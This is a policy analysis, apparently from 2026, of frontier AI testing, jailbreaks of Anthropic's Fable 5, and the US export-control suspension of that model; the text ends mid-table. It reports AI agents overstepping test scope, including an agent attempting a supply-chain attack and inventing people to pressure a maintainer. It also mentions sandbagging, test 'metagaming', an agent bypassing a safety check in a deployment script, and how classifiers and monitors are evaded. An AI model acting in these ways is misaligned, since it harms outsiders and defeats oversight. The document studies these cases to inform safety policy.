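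UK AISI's runs in July are much better documented. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, but nobody told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

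In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought several attempts had come close and only human vigilance had stopped them.

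An unsanctioned action occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These are poor estimates of how often either model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in one long effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A mistake in the prompt also led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The mistake doesn't explain everything, since agents with the right instructions sometimes went beyond the scope too.

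The runs do show that Mythos 5 would try to deceive a real person without specific instructions to do so. Scientific American reports that the institute called this the clearest example it had seen. The institute wasn't looking for deception when it found this, seven weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its first partners, so a 30-day review before that release would have ended long before the discovery.

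The incident also shows that testing can itself be dangerous. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the institute noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It then stopped all the runs within an hour. A tester who switches off a model's classifiers and connects it to the internet is running a more dangerous system than the public will get. The American framework's secure environments might prevent a repeat if officials design them to contain the model as well as prevent theft. But Axios reports that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release. If a similar incident happened during an American review, the public might never hear of it.

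In September, AISI studied similar behaviour in a simulation. It found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on.

This is better evidence for comparing models than the July incident, because the institute set out to measure the behaviour. Socket, a software-security company, describes another test in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for relatively severe misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra therefore looks better behaved than Sol on this test, but worse than earlier OpenAI models on the British one.

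Both results can be right, because the British test concerned one kind of attack, while many of the flagged cases in the larger simulation involve office and engineering work, such as altering a deployment script to get around a safety check. A government that saw only one of these tests could easily have misjudged which model was safer overall.

### What a month of testing can establish

If a test finds a danger, the danger exists, at least under the conditions of the test, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 sessions. The chance that 122 independent runs would all miss it is 0.999¹²², or about 89%. Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a service with a million sessions a day would produce about 1,000 cases in that time.

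That calculation assumes that failures occur at random, but attackers search for requests that work, which makes failures more likely. Twenty testers working eight hours a day for 30 days put in 4,800 hours. If 10,000 people each spend half an hour trying to break the public version on its first day, they put in 5,000 hours.

Testers can sometimes show that a danger is absent, but only when the model falls far short of the ability the danger requires. UK AISI has a set of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. A model that failed the easiest tier, even with good tools and its safeguards off, would be very unlikely to take over a company's network. But there would be little reason to give a model that weak a frontier review. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%.

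A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. When researchers push Astra to underperform, it can do so without being noticed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings.

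The July runs raise the opposite possibility, that a model might mistake reality for a test. The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, leaves unclear how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. Its behaviour looks less sinister if it thought the maintainer was fictional, but the danger to the maintainer was the same.

Testing a model in a sealed simulation protects outsiders, but the model may more easily recognise it as a test. Live internet access makes the test more realistic, but it can hurt someone. The institute now requires its evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These changes seem right after what happened in July, even if they make the results somewhat less realistic.

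Even a perfect test applies only to the version tested. About a month after the original launch of Mythos Preview, the institute tested a newer version, which completed a second cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed that range before.

Safeguards can change even faster, and the changes do not always make them stricter. Anthropic has said it will keep refining Fable 5's new classifier to block fewer innocent requests. That is reasonable, but a careless adjustment could also let dangerous requests through. Anthropic promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to jailbreaks and misuse. As worded, the promise does not cover a classifier that Anthropic relaxes because customers complained.

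A month of testing is still useful. Testers can find weaknesses before criminals do and confirm that a developer has fixed a known one. If experts with good access fail to break a model in 30 days, most casual attackers will probably fail too. But that result would not be enough for officials to certify the model as safe.

### Private evaluators

Private evaluators generally get less access than governments, and the amount depends on the developer. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation of Astra and published the scores. UK AISI intends to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the July incident, but they had not agreed on the scope when UK AISI published its report.

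Researchers without any arrangement have the least access. Anthropic invites them to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, but they can use only the public version with its safeguards on. They can therefore test the safeguards but learn little about what the model can do without them. They can still be useful to governments, since researchers at a private company found the June bypass.

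Private evaluators may inform the public better than governments do, even though governments have better access. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Irregular's scores come closer to this than CAISI's praise for Fable 5, which reached the public through Anthropic. Outsiders can at least ask how Irregular chose its challenges and what the scores mean.

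UK AISI has been valuable because it has a government's access to models and is willing to publish what it finds, but it may be losing that access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relays reports that neither company will let the institute test its new models. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. If the refusals continue, most published evidence about the next models will come from their developers and the firms the developers choose to work with.

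## The government's power to stop a release

A worrying test result does not by itself prevent a model's release. Officials who want to stop the release have to ask the developer to hold the model back, offer the developer something in return, or order the developer not to release it.

### Requests, conditions and orders

A developer can legally refuse a request. A government can attach a condition to something the developer wants from it, such as a contract or a licence, and a developer that rejects the condition goes without. An order is legally binding. A company that breaches an American export control order risks large fines, and its managers risk prison.

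| Date in 2026 | What officials did | Type | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | Asked Anthropic to fix a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, by David Sacks's account | Request | Anthropic refused |
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Order | Anthropic switched both models off |
| By 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | Request | OpenAI limited it to approved customers |
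| 26 June | Exempted approved organisations from the licence for Mythos 5, after Anthropic made commitments about future releases | Condition | Anthropic restored their access |
| August | Invited developers into the voluntary testing framework | Request | Officials have not named the participants |

The table leaves out Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's limits on Astra's most advanced cyber work in September, because the companies announced those as their own decisions.

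The approval of 26 June was in effect conditional on Anthropic's cooperation, though nobody wrote it as a bargain. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and then granted the exemption. He could do this only because his earlier order meant Anthropic needed a licence to serve its customers, which gave officials something the company wanted very badly.

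A request can also work much like an order if refusing it has consequences. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) relays Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and turned to export controls after Anthropic refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. This is a single case, and officials had a specific worry about Fable 5, but OpenAI knew what had followed Anthropic's refusal when it received its own request later that month.

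### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June, after showing them to the government. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

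Then the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. In July, a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler about this, and he would not confirm it. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

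Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model, transferring it, or making it available to any foreign national anywhere. This covered foreigners living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *License to model* (2026). By midnight it had disabled both models for all users.

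The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic says that officials offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, and that it had to identify for itself the report it believed was behind the order. The company called the order a misunderstanding. Bloomberg first made the letter public on 16 June.

Two days later, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they ask whether the department gave the developer a chance to fix the problem first, whether models still on sale had the same capability, what criteria would end the restriction, and who in the administration could end it. A company in Anthropic's position would need these answers, and members of Congress who follow AI closely could not find them in public sources.

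The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not identify them in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A user's location does not establish nationality, since a Canadian in Chicago is still a foreign national. Many requests also come through other companies' software, where the person asking does not log in to Anthropic directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a business with Fable 5 built into its coding tools might itself have to keep foreign employees and contractors from reaching the model indirectly. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality.

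Nationality was also a poor way to decide who could safely use the model. A jailbreak works for anyone who types it, and some ransomware gangs have American members. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans, including criminals, would have kept access to a model that the government thought unsafe. Anthropic couldn't, so it shut the model down for everyone, which protected the public better than the order required.

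On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed. On 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 had been unavailable to the public for 19 days.

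When the controls ended, Anthropic could legally offer Mythos 5 to anyone it chose. But on the same day, it said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to the rest of its Glasswing partners, so officials kept some influence over who could use the model after giving up the legal power to decide.

### Export controls and deemed exports

American export controls, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that BIS enforces, cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The deemed-export rule extends the controls to sharing such information with foreign nationals inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to China.

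BIS usually publishes a rule that lists the controlled items, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it needs a licence from now on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China. The "is informed" letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

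Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 act lets the department place interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and may not yet be on the existing lists. The regulations also let BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

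Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Danish nurse. The emerging-technology power has a process for interagency review and public notice, and the House members asked whether Commerce had followed it. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one. Kessler may be right about the letters, but that doesn't settle whether the department could use the emerging-technology power without public notice.

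### Is using a hosted model an export?

The biggest legal doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer. According to Rozenshtein's analysis, that depends on whether the controlled item is the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case. Sending a copy abroad would look like an ordinary export of technology, and letting a foreign employee work with them in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling their export would affect almost nobody except Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein notes that some of them might be the researchers who could fix the bypass.

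The model's answers could also count as technology. If export rules cover a piece of attack software and the model explains to a foreigner how to build it, the explanation is arguably information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory targets the actual danger. However, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and identified no controlled items that the answers would help anyone make. The theory also can't easily justify a ban on all access, because most answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

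Lutnick therefore needs access itself to count as an export, but most existing law is against him. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on these opinions ever since and that BIS still has them on its website. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access alone isn't a "release" of technology. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. The bill makes the government's position harder to defend because it suggests that BIS doesn't already have this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

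The government's best counterargument rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets a rival rebuild much of the model, access resembles a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, so the possibility of laborious reconstruction has not been enough to make something a controlled release.

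The government could also argue, more simply, that a foreign hacker doesn't need the weights, because access is enough if the model will write an exploit on request. This is a persuasive reason for Congress to change the law, but a much weaker argument about what the law already covers.

Lawyers who have defended the order mostly stress its purpose. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", though he wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. The case for the government, as Loveless puts it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model with both civilian and military uses is exactly what they exist to govern. Mayer Brown is sceptical of the order's worldwide scope but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for concern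 about foreign military intelligence. On the public evidence, an order limited to users in China, Russia and similar countries would have been easier to defend, though it too would have depended on treating access as an export.

### The lawsuit and the November rule

Anthropic did not go to court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington to have the order cancelled. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which a different law protects from some government restrictions.

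The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and may have left the court with little to decide. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster and better results from negotiation than from litigation. That is probably good advice for a company that loses money every day its product is off the market. But it also means the government can use a legally doubtful power very effectively, because the companies affected can't afford to wait for a judge.

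BIS used a different method in a published rule that took effect on 19 November, controlling remote access by regulating the chips in data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, which are plainly exports, BIS did not have to claim that renting computing power is also an export.

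The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's export control on model weights, which BIS had already said it would not enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That was the bureau's one published control on weights, and the new rule instead restricts access to the computers that run AI models. To stop another hosted model, officials may well have to send another letter and rely on the same disputed theory.

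### Other powers the government could use

Commerce could put AI models on its control list openly. Mayer Brown suggests using BIS's holding category for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then know which technical features worry the government, and all of them would face the same control. Listing models would not solve the problem of remote access, since BIS would still need to show that a user's session is an export.

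The Treasury can impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so they apply to hosted access more easily than export controls do. But the act exempts informational materials, and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers qualify. A separate 2019 order on information technology was designed to block dangerous foreign products from entering the United States, so it would be odd to use it to stop the export of an American product.

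Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to make sure the military got what it needed. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. The US government could therefore try to use the act to demand information about a model or to get priority access to it. Using it to keep a model from the public would be much harder to justify, because the act is mainly about getting things produced and delivered.

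Officials can also put pressure on a company through government purchasing, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company loses contracts and its reputation suffers, but this doesn't stop it from selling to everyone else.

None of these laws clearly authorizes officials to stop an American company from offering a dangerous model to Americans. Export controls and sanctions require a foreign connection, which is why concern about a jailbreak that anyone could use led to an order about nationality.

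### Is the American system voluntary?

The argument that the developer decides whether and when to release its model has two premises: that Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing, and that participation in the testing framework is optional.

The first premise is true but narrow. Under the White House text, "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing. The Washington Times (2026) describes this as explicitly prohibiting any interpretation that would turn the early-access window into a licence. But the clause applies only to section 3, which sets up the framework, and does not forbid an agency from requiring a licence under another law. Under section 5(a), the order does not impair any authority that agencies already have by law, and that includes Commerce's power over exports. Lutnick's letter therefore didn't violate the order, even though it required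 licences for two AI models ten days after the president signed the order.

The second premise is also formally true. Section 3(b) describes things that developers "would be able to" do, and the order contains no penalty for staying out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. But when a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, he replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies thinking of skipping the order's pathway are now aware of this. His answer supports HSF Kramer's earlier conclusion that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part.

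A developer that stays out of the framework risks an order restricting its models, but joining doesn't guarantee that it will avoid one. The agencies had not yet built the framework when Lutnick sent his letter, so Anthropic can't have been punished for refusing to join it. Anthropic had given officials early access to its models, and they still ordered the models restricted three days after launch.

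The framework itself can fairly be called voluntary even though officials also have compulsory powers, since every voluntary scheme operates alongside compulsory laws. A restaurant can choose whether to join a food-quality scheme, for example, and health inspectors can close it either way. But restaurant owners can read the hygiene rules and appeal against a closure. AI developers have no published rules about when officials will use their power to close them down, so they have good reason to agree to whatever officials ask.

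### Acting fast on incomplete evidence

The government's case for the June order starts from the fact that a suspension can be undone and a cyberattack often can't. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable, that Anthropic had declined to act, and that export controls were a last resort. Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was, but officials did not know on 12 June who was right, and studying the method for a few weeks would have given attackers time to use it. Loveless describes the cautious approach as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

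This reasoning can justify an order that turns out to have been unnecessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials see a 5% chance that a bypass will lead to $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million. If a shutdown costs Anthropic and its customers $30 million a day, a three-day shutdown costs $90 million and is worth it, even though the fear will prove unfounded 19 times out of 20.

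But the need to act before the evidence is complete is a poor justification for a long suspension. By the same figures, the shutdown has cost $510 million after 17 days, more than the expected damage, and by then officials should know much more about the bypass than they did on the first evening. Nor does the need for speed justify withholding from Anthropic the evidence that officials already had, since the company needed it to fix the problem.

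In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order fell short. Rozenshtein quotes a proposal Amodei had made only days earlier, under which the government could block a model found to present unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic benefits from a process that would have made the June order harder to issue, but it had asked for the law before it received the letter, so it did not adopt the position in response to the order.

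The two sides' positions are easier to combine than their dispute suggests. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately on limited evidence but require them to give the developer that evidence within a day or two. The suspension would end after a week unless an independent reviewer extended it. The government would keep the speed it says it needs, the developer would know what to fix, and a mistaken order would end soon even if nobody in the administration wanted to admit the mistake. The law could also cover all users, so officials would not have to present a safety problem as an export issue.

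The main objection to giving officials a clear power to suspend models is that those who now hesitate to stretch export law might use it often, and even a week's suspension is expensive. Short deadlines and independent review would limit this, but officials would still be tempted to suspend any model that might cause embarrassment. Still, officials have already acted without a clear power. Just Security argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except more private, one-off directives. Kessler told the House committee that he expects more rules on frontier releases, but that he does not think more regulation means more national security.

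## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the legitimate work they block

Anthropic and the government both thought the model underneath Fable 5 could do harm. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company sold Fable 5 to the public because it trusted the safeguards to keep attackers from using those skills. Officials did not trust the safeguards to do this, so they stepped in.

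### How the layers work together

Training the model to refuse is the most basic of Anthropic's safeguard layers, and it is unreliable because the model has also learned to follow instructions. In *Explained*, Kumari attributes jailbreaks partly to this conflict between helping and refusing.

A classifier has only one task, so it may still catch a jailbreak that works on the model. It can check the user's request, the model's answer, or the model's activations, which are the numbers its network computes as it runs. Kumari reports that in an Anthropic test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. OpenAI is developing classifiers that check activations and can interrupt a dangerous answer or stop the model from using its tools.

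Refusals and classifiers act while the user waits for an answer, whereas monitoring lets the developer look for patterns afterwards. One question about a company's network settings looks innocent, but forty in a week about a company the user doesn't work for look like preparation for a break-in. The developer can see this pattern only if it has kept the records. With 30 days of records, for example, it can review a month of an account's activity and, when someone reports a new jailbreak, search that month for other people who used the same method. An attacker who works slowly enough may escape detection, because the early requests have been deleted by the time the later ones look suspicious. Keeping records longer would help, but it would also keep honest customers' private code on the developer's servers for longer.

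Monitoring also limits how often an attacker can try. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests at random. An attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. The attacker can open another account, so the developer also needs some control over who gets one. In practice, layered safeguards protect less well than this arithmetic suggests, because a request unlike any of the training examples may get past every layer.

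Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so an honest programmer still gets some help, and an attacker gets only what an ordinary Opus 4.8 account would have provided. This works only as long as the older model is safe to offer widely. Anthropic also tells users about the switch. That is fair to honest users, who would otherwise wonder why the answer was worse, but attackers also learn which attempts failed.

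### Which requests the classifiers block

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four groups by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
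| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its security), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

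Defenders probably lose the most in the high-risk group. A hospital's security consultant and a ransomware gang may send the same request, and the only difference is that the hospital has agreed to the consultant's attack. A classifier can't detect that consent from the text of the request. Anthropic says it will block such work until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors", so even with a much better classifier, it would still have to decide whom to trust.

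The rule on finding flaws is sensible but hard to apply. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, because defenders gain more from fixing those than attackers gain from learning about them. It wants to stop the model from finding the very complex flaws that usually only top experts can find. But the classifier often has to act before anyone knows what is in the code, and the set of flaws it should allow changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

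Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it bans outright, such as ways to avoid detection. It bans them because attackers use them so often and so effectively.

### What the safety margin costs

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by also blocking some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An invented example shows why each increase burdens legitimate users more than the last. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the developer can choose between two settings.

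| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5% | 15% |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Number of harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | 149,850 |

The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests than the looser one but blocks 99,900 more harmless ones, or 11,100 for each additional harmful request stopped. The looser setting, by comparison, blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. Only about 2% of the 50,940 requests it blocks are harmful, because almost everyone who uses the model is honest.

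Whether 11,100 false alarms is too many depends on what each one costs. If the older model answers nearly as well and each false alarm wastes 50 cents' worth of the user's time, stopping one more harmful request costs $5,550. That is worth paying if the request would have helped someone shut down a hospital, but not if it came from a teenager who would have got nowhere. Some blocked users, though, are defenders who needed the stronger model to find a flaw before an attacker did, and a false alarm could cost them far more than 50 cents.

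The burden also falls very unevenly. Someone who asks Fable 5 for recipes will rarely trigger a cyber classifier, but a security analyst at a small water company may trigger it every day. Glasswing partners can avoid much of the problem by using Mythos 5, so most of the burden falls on defenders outside the programme and on programmers whose ordinary work resembles security work. Anthropic also loses some annoyed customers. Most of the people the margin protects, such as the hospital's patients, are not inconvenienced and never learn that it exists.

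### The Amazon finding

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The dispute is about whether this mattered.

Anthropic concludes that the bypass reached only into the safety margin and unblocked nothing beyond routine defensive work. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, at least eight, could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

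These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but they show much less about the bypass itself. A flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit is too easy to show what Fable 5 would have done with much harder code once the researchers were past its safeguards. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its account of the redeployment doesn't describe a test on harder targets.

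Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, agrees with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thinks Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says the government's response "seems way out of line" with Amazon's report. She had read the report, though at Anthropic's request.

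The government has said much less about the technical details. Lutnick's letter gave none, though Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Amodei told senior officials in several calls that the bypass was narrow (Fortune, 2026, citing Politico), but they went ahead anyway. The Decoder cites an Axios source who said that officials saw a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic handled the release, and that the escalation may have had less to do with the security risk than with the company's relations with the government.

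Officials may also have had more evidence than the public has seen. According to the Center for a New American Security's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), they had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several companies besides Amazon. Anthropic's comparison covers only the Amazon report, so it would address only part of their concern.

Amazon had reason to neither overstate nor understate the problem, since it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and its own researchers had found the problem. It later helped Anthropic review the evidence. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, says the researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. That sounds much worse than Anthropic's "routine defensive cybersecurity work", but both could accurately describe the same list of flaws. The article discloses that Ng sits on Amazon's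 board.

Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover other techniques. It is unclear how much the block achieves, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which was able to find the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. If Anthropic is right about the finding, the classifier keeps almost nothing from attackers, and its main benefit was persuading the government to let the model return. If the bypass would have worked on harder code, the classifier is more useful, but officials also had more reason to worry than Anthropic admits.

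Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that people had already found the first release too restrictive. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and of blocks on basic biology questions. The biology blocks probably have another cause, since Anthropic built the new classifier for cyber requests. Anthropic's posts on the change give no false-alarm rate for either version, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above with real figures.

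### How well safeguards have held since

Outside testers have had mixed results against the leading models. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences withstood about 198,000 attempts, totalling 1,700 hours of attacks, without a universal jailbreak. UK AISI developed a stronger attack method in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

The institute also got through Fable 5's safeguards before launch. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card records that the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so this one presumably did not unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Even so, officials who had read the model card had some reason to doubt that the safeguards were extraordinarily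 strong, which Anthropic says was CAISI's verdict.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an independent comparison released in July by the non-profit FAR.AI, was more favorable to Anthropic. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. The comparison came out four weeks after Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, so it may be weak evidence about the version that alarmed the government. FAR.AI also tests models for many of the developers it ranks, which gives it expertise but also some reason to stay on good terms with them.

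By November testers were covering newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for a 50% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 against Neon. The tracker also found that such safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, so a low success rate on the first try can be misleading.

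These figures don't apply to hacking. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help with a chemical weapon, so a developer can block such requests strictly without stopping much legitimate work. Security professionals ask every day for the same help attackers want, so equally strict blocking would also block legitimate requests.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds the scores.

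The table applies the draft to the Amazon finding and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak. This jailbreak is a single prompt that gets a model to write working exploits for almost any software, faster than an expert could with any public tool.

| Measure | What raises the score | Amazon finding | Invented universal jailbreak |
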